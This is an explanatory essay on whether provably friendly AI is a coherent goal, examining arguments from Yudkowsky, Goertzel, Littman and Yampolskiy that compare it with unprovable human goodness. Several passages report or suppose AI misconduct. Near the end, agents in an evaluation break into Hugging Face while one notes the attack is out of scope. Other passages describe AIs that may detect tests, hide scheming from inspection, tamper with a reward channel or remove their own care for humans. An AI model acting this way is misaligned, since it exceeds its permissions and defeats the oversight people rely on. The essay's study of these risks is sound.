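# Is provably friendly behaviour a coherent target when humans are not provably friendly?

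## What "provably friendly" means

"Provably friendly AI" means an artificial intelligence, usually imagined as far more capable than any person, with a mathematical proof that it will behave well toward humanity. The phrase comes from arguments in the 2000s about how to build advanced AI safely. Critics have doubted whether anyone can define "friendly" precisely and whether a proof could cover anything as complicated as a mind. Some of them add that no human meets the standard either.

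### Friendly AI

This use of "friendly" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the design study *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, and by whatever those systems later become.

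Yudkowsky uses "Friendly", with a capital F, as a technical term that refers only to outward behaviour people would roughly call friendly. The definition leaves open what produces that behaviour, so a designer need not copy the human instincts for friendship. The everyday word suggests warm feelings and perhaps an agreeable manner, but a system with no feelings and no small talk could still be Friendly. A cheerful chatbot that manipulated its users would fail the definition. The definition also doesn't rule out particular acts in every case. Most cases of an AI killing a human would count as unFriendly, but Yudkowsky gives the example of a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it, and allows that an AI might face such circumstances too.

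Unlike the everyday word, the term also requires that friendliness last as the system becomes much more intelligent than its makers. Yudkowsky therefore rules out any design that works only while the AI stays limited or believes something false.

Two of the book's requirements set the standard for what is good enough. First, the definition of Friendliness must be at least as sharp as the intuitions people already share. For example, Yudkowsky reckons that probably 95% of people would agree that an AI which exterminates humanity to solve a mathematical problem has been unFriendly. Second, the risk of the AI going wrong should be smaller than the risk of an "upload" going wrong, meaning a person whose mind has been copied into a computer and who has then improved it to superintelligence. Both requirements use humans as the standard and neither mentions proof. Yudkowsky concedes near the end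 of the book that some risk will always remain. Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he restated the aim as what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree.

### Specification, verification and proof

Proving a system friendly would first require a specification, which states what the system must and must not do precisely enough to check the system against it. Verification means establishing that the system meets its specification, by proof or by weaker evidence such as testing. A formal proof is a derivation from stated assumptions that a person or machine can check step by step.

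A specification can be precise and still wrong. For example, if the specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as often as it occurred there.

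Now suppose the program starts with an empty list and takes the input numbers one at a time, putting each into its proper place among those already there. A tester could run it on thousands of lists and find no fault. That would be good evidence, but it would cover almost none of the possible inputs, since ten 32-bit numbers alone can form about 10^96 of them. (The problem is larger for autonomous machines. MIRI (2014) quoted an assessment that testing all their possible states and inputs is becoming impossible.) A proof can cover every input. The empty list is in order. If the list is in order before an insertion, it is in order afterwards, because the new number goes just before the first number larger than it, or at the end if there is none. The insertion also adds that number and removes nothing. So after every step the list is in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far, whatever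 they are and however many there are. Programmers call a property that stays true through every step an invariant.

The conclusion holds only if the assumptions do, and this proof assumes that the computer compares two numbers correctly and that its memory does not fail. It also covers nothing the specification leaves out. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from ordinary processors by timing how they use memory. A program could satisfy its specification and still leak secrets this way if the specification ignored timing. The Computing Research Association's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) cited the attacks as a reason for broader theorems, which would span hardware and software and include timing in what an attacker can observe.

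A proof can also be mistaken. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) describes a digital signature scheme from 2007 whose designers supplied a four-page proof for one of their theorems. Two years later, another team showed that the "provably secure" scheme was easy to break. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

### Four questions

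The phrase "provably friendly AI" combines four separate questions. Can anyone define friendliness as a coherent target, meaning a goal that is clearly described, free of contradiction and possible in principle to meet? Could a friendly system exist, even if nobody knows how to make one? Can people build one? Could anyone prove that it is friendly?

The four questions can have different answers. A sorting program can be correct whether or not anybody ever proves it. Likewise, a friendly system might exist, and people might even build it, without a proof. A proof about a finished system would need a definition of friendliness and would settle all four questions at once, but a failure to find a proof settles none of them. So even a sound argument that nobody can prove an AI friendly needs a further step to show that friendliness is meaningless or unachievable.

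Yudkowsky made one of these distinctions in 2001. He wrote that as long as nearly everyone thinks it bad for an AI to wipe out the human species, the programmers have at least one definite target, and "whether we can successfully hit the target is another question".

### How "provably" entered the debate

By January 2005, proof had become part of Yudkowsky's own account. In a mailing-list post, *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005), he defined Friendliness, in the technical sense, as an invariant that provably holds for a "recursively self-improving optimizer". An optimizer here is a program that searches for the actions that best serve some goal. A recursively self-improving one rewrites its own code to search better, and the improved version then does the same. As with the sorting program, the proof shows that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it. Here, each step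 is a revision the AI makes to itself.

Proof matters here because small errors accumulate. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wanted techniques strong enough to keep a guarantee intact through a billion consecutive self-modifications. If each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would survive a billion rewrites only about 37% of the time. However, in a 2005 comment that MIRI later reprinted, Yudkowsky observed that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, provided the axioms are consistent, because the steps are not independent sources of failure.

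In the January 2005 post, Yudkowsky raised a caveat that critics would also raise later. He imagined an AI provably committed to maximising its "reward channel", which the designer pictures as a big green button. The AI might alter the channel to refer to an internal counter, and the theorem would still hold, but "you would have proved something unhelpful". He split the work into four problems: finding a class of invariants that allow such proofs, designing an optimizer that proves it obeys a given invariant, translating a human intention into an invariant, and intending something good. He hoped for perhaps 90% confidence in the link between intention and invariant, well short of the near-certainty he expected about the transistors.

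The label appears in the writing of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had for a time held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. In *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), Goertzel reported that Yudkowsky had often said a "(mathematically) provably Friendly AI" was desirable, and he repeated the attribution three days later in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). Yudkowsky objected in a comment under the first post. The proof he had in mind concerned only what happens inside the processor. It would show that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal given its beliefs, and will preserve this property as it modifies itself, but not that the outcome in the physical world will be good.

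Goertzel rewrote the passage to distinguish an "internally" Friendly AI from a "physically" Friendly one. He cared about the second and thought its connection to the first was unclear. He imagined aliens who annihilate any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. An internally Friendly AI that crossed this threshold would cause a catastrophe through no fault of its own. One can assume that such cases won't arise, but one then has to state that assumption.

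In October 2010 Goertzel published his better-known essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the think tank IEET also carried. He attributed to the Institute the view that progress toward advanced AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human thought) without a "provably non-dangerous" design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had found no clear argument for this in print, so he assembled one from four premises. The first is that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy is likely to drift into something with little respect for people. The third is that a self-improving AI may well leap ahead too fast for anyone to stop it. The fourth is that such a leap will probably end badly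 unless it begins from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the other three.

He complained that people rarely explain "provably". A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under some assumptions, so he suggested that the phrase might mean an AI whose safety follows from mathematical arguments and assumptions that "some responsible party" believes reasonable. He left open whether that party was the great majority of scientists or the Institute itself.

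He also argued that friendliness is nebulous and that nobody knows how to reduce it to the precise goal a theorem would have to refer to. Any proof about a physical machine also depends on current physics, which physicists may revise. He strongly suspected that high intelligence on a realistic amount of computing power requires a good deal of unpredictability. He thought his own GOLEM design might lead to provable safety, but it would need far too much computation to be practical.

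He put the Institute's position in his own words, and admitted that they were approximate. His essay was prompted by a flood of comments on his blog from people under the Institute's influence, to the effect that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was as good as killing everyone. Those comments are better evidence of what the Institute's followers thought than of what it published. MIRI stated in 2013 that its staff try to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly", because readers so often take them for a 100% guarantee, and that a search had found no case of Yudkowsky using that exact phrase. A year later it added some similar phrases that a reader had sent in. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI", without explaining it, and had described "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" as part of the only way he could see to create a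 Friendly AI. At other times he asked for knowledge and did not mention proof. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), for example, the lesson he draws from his early plans is to go no further "until I know positively that the ground is safe".

Goertzel was right that MIRI considered proof necessary for Friendly AI, which is the claim he was attacking. MIRI wrote that a design proved correct might work, and that "if we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work". It did not consider proof sufficient, because the specification of friendliness might miss something that people care about. MIRI thought this was more likely than in computer security, because specifying friendliness involves a lot of philosophy. Nor did MIRI expect to verify a whole AGI; one possibility it mentioned was to build only the top layer of control so that proofs could cover it. Its ambition was still formal.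 According to a 2013 version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, its research agenda included making coherent extrapolated volition precise enough to serve as a program specification.

Some later researchers gave up proof as the standard, while others kept it but changed what they hoped to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed AI that provably meets requirements specified by humans. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the British research agency ARIA, suggested combining proofs with scientific world models. These are mathematical descriptions of the environment, and any proof about a system's effects relies on them. ARIA moved this work into a broader area on trust in August 2026. Meeting stated requirements is a narrower goal than being friendly, and people still have to decide what the requirements should be.

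Humans matter to the argument because they are the only general intelligences whose behaviour is well known, and nobody has proved that any of them is benevolent. Anyone who demands such a proof for a machine is therefore holding it to a standard that no known mind has met.

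## The argument from unproven humans

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the comparison with humans in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*. Asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting general intelligence, he replied that he did not think it was possible, since "humans aren't even provably friendly to us" after thousands of years of practice in negotiating with them. The remark was offhand, and elsewhere in the interview he apologised for being flip. According to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he did not think work on long-term AI risk was valuable. In *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, he still maintained that people are in charge and programs are not.

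Littman concluded only that nobody can prove an AI friendly. Other critics also start from the fact that nobody can prove people friendly, or from something close to it, but they conclude that friendliness has no clear meaning, that an AI with human values would be dangerous, or that nobody knows how to raise a good mind of any kind. They have mostly argued in passing, so their premises need filling in.

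### The missing example

The version about meaning goes like this:

1. If people could say precisely what friendliness is, they could check a person against the description.
2. People have known one another for thousands of years, so by now they would have found at least one person who passes.
3. Nobody has ever shown that anyone passes.
4. So people cannot say precisely what friendliness is, and "provably friendly AI" has no clear meaning.

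The argument from unproven humans bears on whether anyone can define friendliness. If its conclusion were true, there would be no point in asking whether a friendly system could exist, whether people could build one, or whether anyone could prove it friendly.

A description can be clear even when there is no way to tell what satisfies it, though the argument tacitly assumes otherwise. For example, "a person who has never told a lie" is clear, but nobody could confirm that anyone fits it, since that would take a record of everything the person ever said and believed. The argument also assumes that a friendly human exists, but a description can be coherent without an existing example, just as geometers could define the perfect sphere without having one.

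Still, the state of the existing definitions gives the critics some support. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected more than thirty published definitions of the AI control problem and related terms, ranging from building AIs that "will not do nasty things" to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He also quotes Shane Legg, who wrote in 2006, before co-founding the AI company DeepMind, that the only serious way to deal with the problem would be to define friendliness mathematically and prove that certain designs would always remain friendly. Legg suspected that nobody would ever do this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that research on value alignment, which tries to steer AI toward human values, rarely tries to define values at all.

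Formal definitions of alignment do exist. Yampolskiy reproduces one by the researcher Worley. Suppose a human H gives every choice x a number U_H(x), higher for choices H likes better, and an AI A does the same with U_A(x). Then A is aligned with H over a set of choices if, for every x and y in the set, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). That is, whenever the human ranks y at least as high as x, so does the AI.

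This definition is precise, but an AI that gave every choice the same number would satisfy it, because it would never rank one choice below another. Such an AI would be indifferent between rescuing H and killing H. The definition has the same kind of gap as the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies. Writing the definition and finding its gap did not require a provably friendly human, so the lack of such humans is a poor explanation of why friendliness is hard to define. A better explanation is that the definition takes H's values as given, and people disagree about whose values H should stand for.

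### The missing method

Littman's remark is about methods of proving benevolence. People have always needed to know whom to trust with their money, their children and their armies, and they often suffer badly when they choose wrongly. They share a biology with the people they judge and can watch them for decades, yet they have not found a way to prove that someone is benevolent. An AI would be stranger to us than any person and might be a better liar, so nobody should expect to find such a proof for an AI.

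If this argument is right, it settles only whether anyone could prove an AI friendly. It also depends on the premise that a mind is no easier to prove things about when people have built it.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) tries to formalise the link between human safety and AI safety. It proposes that the problem of making general AI safe reduces to the "Safe Human Problem", the problem of making sure that a particular human is safe. In computer science, problem A reduces to problem B when any solution to B would give a solution to A. So the proposed reduction means that anyone who learned to make humans safe could make AI safe too. It doesn't mean that failure with humans implies failure with AI, because making AI safe might be easier.

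That conclusion would require a reduction in the other direction, in which a method for making AI safe would also yield a method for making humans safe. The paper only hints at this, with the remark that altering a human through DNA is in theory as possible as altering source code, and leaves out the formal argument as beyond its scope. The 2020 paper nevertheless asserts that the uncontrollability of AI "can be shown via reduction to the human control problem". The required reduction looks doubtful, since a method that relied on choosing a mind's structure from the start would be of little use with people who already exist.

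Yampolskiy acknowledges this objection and quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wrote that if the task were to control an intelligent machine that arrived ready-made, "we would be toast", but that designers can choose what they build. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but thinks this will fail in practice. In 2020 he estimated that a leading machine learning conference drew over 10,000 people and its safety workshop up to 100, so about 1% of researchers worked on safety. Even if each of them were ten times as productive as everyone else, there would be only about a 9% chance that one of them would build the first general AI, and about a 91% chance that people would have to deal with an arbitrary machine.

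Workshop attendance is weak evidence of who will build what, and a builder who cares about safety may still be unable to prove that their AI is friendly. Current methods of building AI give his pessimism better support. Training sets the numbers in a neural network, and no designer chooses them so that people can reason about them. Developers can still copy the network, rerun it and read every number in it, which nobody can do with a person.

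How hard the proof would be also depends on what it has to show. *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, another set of interviews with readers' comments, includes a remark that demanding provable friendliness is like forbidding babies to be born until someone proves from their DNA that they will never sin. A commenter liked the analogy but thought a closer one would be requiring proof that the person is not a sociopath, since an AI that occasionally lied or cheated would not be a great worry if it felt something like remorse. The commenter believed that DNA tests could already prove this, but another reader looked and found nothing to support that claim.

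Yampolskiy would not accept the easier standard and deliberately holds machines to a higher one than people. He doubts that society will tolerate a machine that makes mistakes only as often as an average person does, and he argues that where the survival of humanity is at risk "there is no such thing as partial safety". The objection that no human could meet his standard does not by itself show that he is wrong to ask it of machines.

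### Unsafe people as a model

Yampolskiy's 2020 paper also uses the human example quite differently, in claiming that an AI would be dangerous because it resembled us. He first argues that different people's values may be impossible to combine, then supposes that alignment with human values succeeds anyway. He calls that success a "pyrrhic victory" because humans "are not safe intelligences". He cites the programmers' maxim "garbage in, garbage out" and concludes that the aligned system would be "just as unsafe as a typical person". The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps the passage almost word for word.

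With premises from the 2016 paper, the argument becomes:

1. A successfully aligned AI has human values.
2. People have human values, and they lie, steal and kill, roughly as far as they can get away with it.
3. A superintelligent AI could get away with far more than any person.
4. So a successfully aligned superintelligent AI would be dangerous.

The hidden premise is that "human values" means the same thing in both lines. In the second line it has to mean whatever drives people's conduct. But someone who lies to a friend for money may be ashamed of it for years. Both the greed and the shame belong to that person, and an AI guided by the shame would not repeat the lie. Coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt to identify the values people would stand by after reflection. The argument is therefore a good objection to defining a friendly AI as one whose motives copy ours, but it does not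 show that every definition of friendliness fails.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker make the point more sharply. Many researchers hoped to make AI safe by solving the "value learning problem", which means getting a system to learn what people value. Humans have already solved it, they argue, since nearly all of them learn human values, yet humans are "anything but safe". This does show that knowing people's values is not enough to make an agent safe, because a poisoner may know exactly what the victim wants. For an AI to be friendly, those values would also have to govern what it does.

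A commenter in *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, a forum discussion, made the same complaint: "Ted Bundy had human values." Bundy was an American serial killer. The commenter guessed that training an AI only on examples of nice people would take more than ten petabytes of good data on the lives of saints. That figure is unreliable, since it is a rough inference from how much information a brain might hold. Choosing the data would still be difficult, because someone would have to decide who counts as a saint.

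This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about the missing example. A critic who calls human conduct unsafe must already have some idea of safe conduct that humans fall short of. Saying that Bundy lacked friendliness, for example, requires some idea of what friendliness is.

Yampolskiy's target is also more demanding than friendliness. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" A car that takes the order literally stops in the middle of the highway. One with some common sense pulls over to the shoulder. A third infers that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. A fourth, without being asked, stops at the gym because it predicts that a workout would do the passenger good. People who keep control can cause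 harm by giving unsafe orders, but they lose control if the machine decides for them.

He admits that stronger minds sometimes treat weaker ones well, as parents do their babies, but he objects that babies are not in control. That is a serious objection to where Friendly AI might lead, but it is not an argument that friendliness is incoherent.

The 2016 paper concludes that all the steps on the path to friendly AI are "simply impossible", but the reasons it gives are narrower. Human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody can understand them and program them in, and fixing them would change humanity into something else. Even if the values were fixed and consistent, nobody could know that a self-improving intelligence would keep to them. Programs also have bugs, and hardware fails. From this the paper infers that "at best we will end up with a probabilistically safe system", which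 is a much weaker conclusion than impossibility. The 2020 paper goes further and denies that a controllable superintelligence can exist, relying more on impossibility results from other fields than on the record of human beings. It quotes Yudkowsky's answer that a single counterexample would refute such a claim, and it recommends putting more effort into safety, since people "can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts".

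### Raising an AI like a child

At the AGI-12 conference in 2012, some designers proposed keeping AI safe by raising it among people, with interaction and feedback, much as parents raise children. In the forum discussion that followed, one reader asked what these designers say when someone points out that "we don't have a particularly reliable process for producing Friendly children".

The question implies an argument against relying on child-rearing methods to build a friendly AI. No known upbringing reliably produces good people, and parents who do everything right by the standards of their time still sometimes raise a cruel child. So nobody should trust an AI just because someone raised it well.

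Yampolskiy and Spellchecker extend the list of failures beyond the family. They write that people have tried culture, education, law, punishment, reward, religion, oaths, love and even eugenics over millennia, and humans are still not safe. They add that many people grow up with serving God as an ultimate goal, and some later reason their way out of it. An AI taught to be fond of humans might likewise come to regard that fondness as a bias and remove it.

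The argument assumes that an AI would be no easier to bring up than a child. To conclude that nobody can build a friendly AI, it must also assume that upbringing is the only way to make one. *A Simple Solution to the FAI Problem*, a forum post defending education, accepts both assumptions. It claims that nobody can program an AI to be friendly, and that making one friendly is a problem of ethical education "not in principle different" from the one we face with children. If that is right, our poor record with children applies equally to AIs.

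There are reasons to expect an AI to be easier to teach than a child. A developer can restart an AI from the same point a thousand times, change one thing in its education, and discard the copies that turn out badly. Doing that with children would be unethical, and one reader in the discussion joked that ethics committees restrict the search for reliable ways of producing Friendly children. But this method selects for whatever the tests can detect. Another reader remarked that "we'd have Friendly politicians" if people had a reliable way of weeding out the bad cases.

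There are also reasons to expect that making an AI friendly will be harder than raising a child to be. Readers pointed out that children respond to upbringing because they evolved to, and that a monkey, a dog or a fish raised in the same home turns out differently. Small differences in the brain seem to be enough to produce sociopaths, whom nobody can reliably teach to care about others, and an AI may differ from an ordinary child far more than a sociopath does. This strengthens the case against child-rearing as a model, because even its modest success with people depends on evolved traits that an AI might lack.

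Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, make the opposing case but agree that proof is out of reach. A general AI would keep learning from the results of its own actions in a partly random environment, so its design and starting state would not determine its behaviour. They conclude that "our best hope to get safe AGI is to provide it proper education". The first such system would begin with little knowledge and few resources, like a baby, and would be unable to charm its keepers or hide its abilities. Its developers could teach it peaceful ways of reaching its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. They could watch for signs that it was acquiring resources or dangerous skills, and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

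This plan relies less on education than parents do, because it also includes supervision and a chance to stop. It depends on dangerous abilities appearing gradually and on the developers noticing them. Bieger and colleagues also say that nobody could predict the system's behaviour over the middle or long term, even with its full source code, and that is the period people worry about most.

Goertzel defended teaching on other grounds. His intuition was that OpenCog, the general AI his team was building, would very likely become loving and ethical by broad human standards if people taught it to be. He claimed no proof, but said he was relying on knowledge of the architecture and denied that he was mistaking the system for a child. The other side asked him which parts of OpenCog would separate a system that had learned to be friendly from one that had learned to lie, one that would change once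 it left the training environment, and one that had formed the wrong idea of what counts as "human" or "suffering". Goertzel answered that OpenCog explicitly stores its goals and the estimated links from situations and actions to those goals. Developers could inspect these links while the system was young and simple, which parents cannot do with a child, and watch for bad trends as it matured. But he conceded that the links in a complex system might be hard to understand, and his team was too busy building OpenCog to work the argument out.

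### Values that conflict and change

The newest related doubt rests on the fact that human values conflict and change, not on humans being unproven. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Gerrit Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general even where someone does define it, and that it may not prevent serious harm even where it succeeds.

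The claim about definition is partly that people want different things, and social-choice results suggest that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. Even once a target is chosen, it can be hard to find out what people intend and what an action will lead to. The target also changes over time, and AI may contribute to the change. If people who talk to AI systems every day gradually come to accept more independence for them, the systems will have changed the standard people judge them by. Großmann calls this "performative target shift".

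Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from bad results. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Given what anyone knew then, this would have been reasonable behaviour. If transformers later did great harm, anyone judging only by consequences would have to call that AI misaligned. Großmann would set the standard in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence.

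A target can change and still be clear. "Obey the law as it stands" is a usable instruction even though the law changes every year. The case is harder when the system influences the change, because it could then meet the standard by altering it.

The second claim concerns whether people can build a friendly system and whether anyone could prove it friendly. Großmann cites mathematical limits on verification, the failures of monitoring, and the fact that training on a finite set of examples cannot guarantee what a system learned from them. Wide use also multiplies rare failures, so a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. But he concedes, "Narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions." An agent confined to a list of approved actions would have an objective of this kind. He denies that there can be a general guarantee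 for systems operating in an open world.

One of his examples shows that a clear target does not ensure good behaviour. In 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that its peers were doing it anyway, but carried on. It could state what its operators intended, so an undefined target does not explain its behaviour.

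The third claim concerns groups rather than single systems. According to Großmann, a group does not inherit the alignment of its members. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. If he is right, even a proof that each agent was friendly would not establish how the agents would behave together, and the same would be true of a committee of provably benevolent people. The evidence so far is limited, and he acknowledges that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

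## The reply that no proven human is needed

Littman and several other critics start from the fact that nobody has ever proved a human being friendly. Whether this implies anything about machines is partly a question of logic. If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, its conclusion is true, so anything that could be proved friendly in this way is friendly. But something might be friendly even though nobody could prove it.

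Nobody has proved a person friendly, but P concerns whether someone could. Nobody has ever had a complete description of a person to reason from, so past failures are weak evidence about what could be proved from one. Still, suppose the critics are right and no human has P.

### What follows if no human has P

A world could have only two inhabitants, a human and a machine, both friendly. Nobody could prove that the human, Anna, is friendly, but someone could prove that the machine is. No human in this world has P, yet the word "friendly" has a meaning there, friendly things exist, and a machine has P. So "no human has P" does not entail that F is meaningless, that nothing has F, or that no machine has P. This holds even if the real world is nothing like Anna's, because an inference is invalid if its premise could be true while its conclusion is false.

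A critic who calls the story about Anna meaningless because it uses the word "friendly" must also give up P. If "friendly" means nothing, then "nobody could prove a human friendly" means nothing either, and it cannot support the claim that F is meaningless. The critic can still say that every attempt to define "friendly" fails in some case. That may be true, but it is an argument about definitions, and the lack of humans proven friendly does not support it.

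Each conclusion does follow if the critic adds enough to the premise. To show that F is meaningless, the critic could add that a word for a human quality has meaning only if someone could prove that it applies to at least one human. Some philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s held a loosely related view, that a statement about the world has meaning only if experience could in principle verify it, but even they required observations rather than formal proof. The critic's stronger rule would also make "honest" and "in love" meaningless.

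To show that nothing is friendly, the critic could add the premise that everything friendly is provably friendly, or F(x) → P(x) for every x. It would then follow that no human is friendly. To extend the conclusion to machines, the critic would also need a reason to think that machines cannot be friendly if people are not. The added premise is also very hard to believe, since someone who has looked after a sick neighbour for years is kind even if nobody can prove it.

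The critic could try to show that no machine has P by adding the premise that if anyone could prove a machine friendly, someone could prove a human friendly. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker would have needed a premise like this to infer unsafe AI from unsafe humans. This premise is more plausible than the others, since a general AI would be at least as complicated as a person. But it assumes that people can prove no more about things they designed than about things they found, which is false for some simple tasks.

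### A clerk and a sorting procedure

Suppose a clerk has to put numbered cards in ascending order, three at a time. Even after thirty years without a mistake, nobody can prove that the clerk will always get it right, because the clerk might be tired, misread a 6 as a 9 or take a bribe.

A procedure for the same job compares the first card with the second and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It then does the same with the second and third, and with the first and second again. There is no limit to the number of possible three-card hands, but eight tests are enough to prove that the procedure sorts them all.

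The tests use all eight hands of cards that carry only 0 or 1, and the procedure sorts every one. For example, it leaves 1, 1, 0 alone at the first step, turns it into 1, 0, 1 at the second and into 0, 1, 1 at the third. If the procedure failed on some other hand, it might leave a 7 in front of a 4. Relabelling that original hand, with 1 on every card of 7 or more and 0 on the rest, would give one of the eight test hands. A larger number never gets a lower label than a smaller one, so the procedure would leave the labels in the same places as the numbers they replaced. (It might skip a swap between two equal labels, but the resulting row of labels would be the same.) It would therefore finish with a 1 in front of a 0 and fail that test. It passed all eight, so it never leaves a 7 in front of a 4, and the same reasoning works for any other pair.

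Computer scientists call this the zero-one principle. It applies to any fixed list of compare-and-swap steps, so 1,024 tests are enough for ten cards, whereas testing every sequence of ten 32-bit numbers would take about 10^96. Testing the clerk on the eight hands would not prove that the clerk always sorts correctly, because the clerk might get bored and make a mistake on the ninth.

Even if the clerk followed the same three steps, the proof would cover only the steps, because nobody can prove that the clerk will follow them. A computer can fail to follow them too, but engineers can also prove things about the computer. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008, describes how they do this for a chip with 155 million transistors. A person chooses the intermediate steps of the proof, one program formally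 proves each one, and a much simpler program checks the result.

Yudkowsky also explains why such proofs are possible. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies two numbers, but engineers still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer can design one bridge to carry a 30-ton lorry, and can leave a safety margin, without having to work out whether any given heap of steel would carry it. Yampolskiy grants the point for simple systems. He accepts that developers can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code, and he calls such a program fully controllable and safe.

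An important limit of the sorting example is that everyone agrees what "sorted" means. Anyone can check that each number in a row of cards is at least as large as the one before. People have no such check for friendliness. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky denied that English sentences like "make people happy" can describe a Friendly AI's values.

Examples of friendly acts do not fill the gap by themselves. Suppose ten yes-or-no features were enough to describe any situation. There would be 1,024 possible situations, and a definition of "friendly" would have to label each one yes or no. If people labelled 1,000 of them, the other 24 could still be labelled either way, so 2^24 definitions, nearly 17 million, would fit the labels given. Real situations have far more than ten features. *Magical Categories*, an essay on how machines learn concepts from examples, makes the same point about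 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Nothing in such an image marks it as a positive example, and an enormous number of concepts fit any practical set of labelled photographs. Which concept the machine learns depends on its built-in biases, and it may not be the one its users meant.

The clerk and the procedure show that "no machine has P" does not follow from "no human has P", but they do not show that any machine has P. If nobody can define friendliness precisely enough, no machine will have P because of that missing definition, rather than because no human has P.

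### How a designed system differs from a person

An engineer can choose a machine's parts so that other people can follow how it works, and can give up some performance to make it easier to check. Nobody chose the wiring of a human brain for that purpose. A tester can also give fresh copies of a program the same test repeatedly, while people remember the tests they have taken.

Today's trained neural networks have only some of these advantages. Developers can copy and rerun them, but being able to read the numbers inside doesn't mean understanding them. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the brain, gives an example in the discussion under his February 2026 post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He imagines a future AI whose picture of the world consists of ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion links of the form "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with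 strength 0.16209". That link might mean a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody would know. A plan would be a list of a few thousand such nodes. Byrnes asks how anyone would work out whether that plan kills 200 million people, particularly if the system consults and edits the whole structure five times a second.

Repeated testing has a weakness too. Byrnes expects a clever AI to tell a test from the real world, and says he has heard that language models already do this. He also doesn't think finding a fault would be enough to fix it. If an inspection showed that an AI was scheming, its developers could delete it and train another, but the same training would probably produce the same result. They could instead train the AI until it passed the inspection, but they might only be teaching it to hide its thoughts.

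Yudkowsky's argument from chips and bridges therefore gives little reassurance about the systems people build now, since it applies to designs that people understand. A designed system can be much easier to reason about than a person, but only if its designers make it so. Some early researchers believed that a trained neural network would turn out intelligent, and in 2006 Yudkowsky compared this belief to alchemy. He also warned that researchers might one day assemble a powerful AI from working pieces without deeply understanding the whole, and still believe it was friendly.

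### "Friendly AI is impossible"

Yudkowsky reports that people often told him Friendly AI was impossible, because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint on it. His first answer is that they had confused ability with motive. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. An AI able to change its goals would likewise judge the change by the goals it already had. It might still make a mistake when rewriting itself, and he suggests it could guard against this with the kind of proof engineers use for chips.

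Yudkowsky's second answer addresses the claim that friendly AI is impossible in theory. This claim implies that no mind that could exist is friendly, so a single counterexample refutes it. He points out that human beings are minds as well, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer".

The answer works against the claim as he states it, but a critic can narrow the claim to "No mind much more intelligent than a human is friendly." This is also a universal claim, but no human is a counterexample to it. Friendliness in Yudkowsky's technical sense has to last as the system becomes far more intelligent than its makers, and no human has faced that test. However, a defender of the narrower claim has to explain why greater intelligence would destroy kindness, and can no longer rely on the general idea that minds are not kind.

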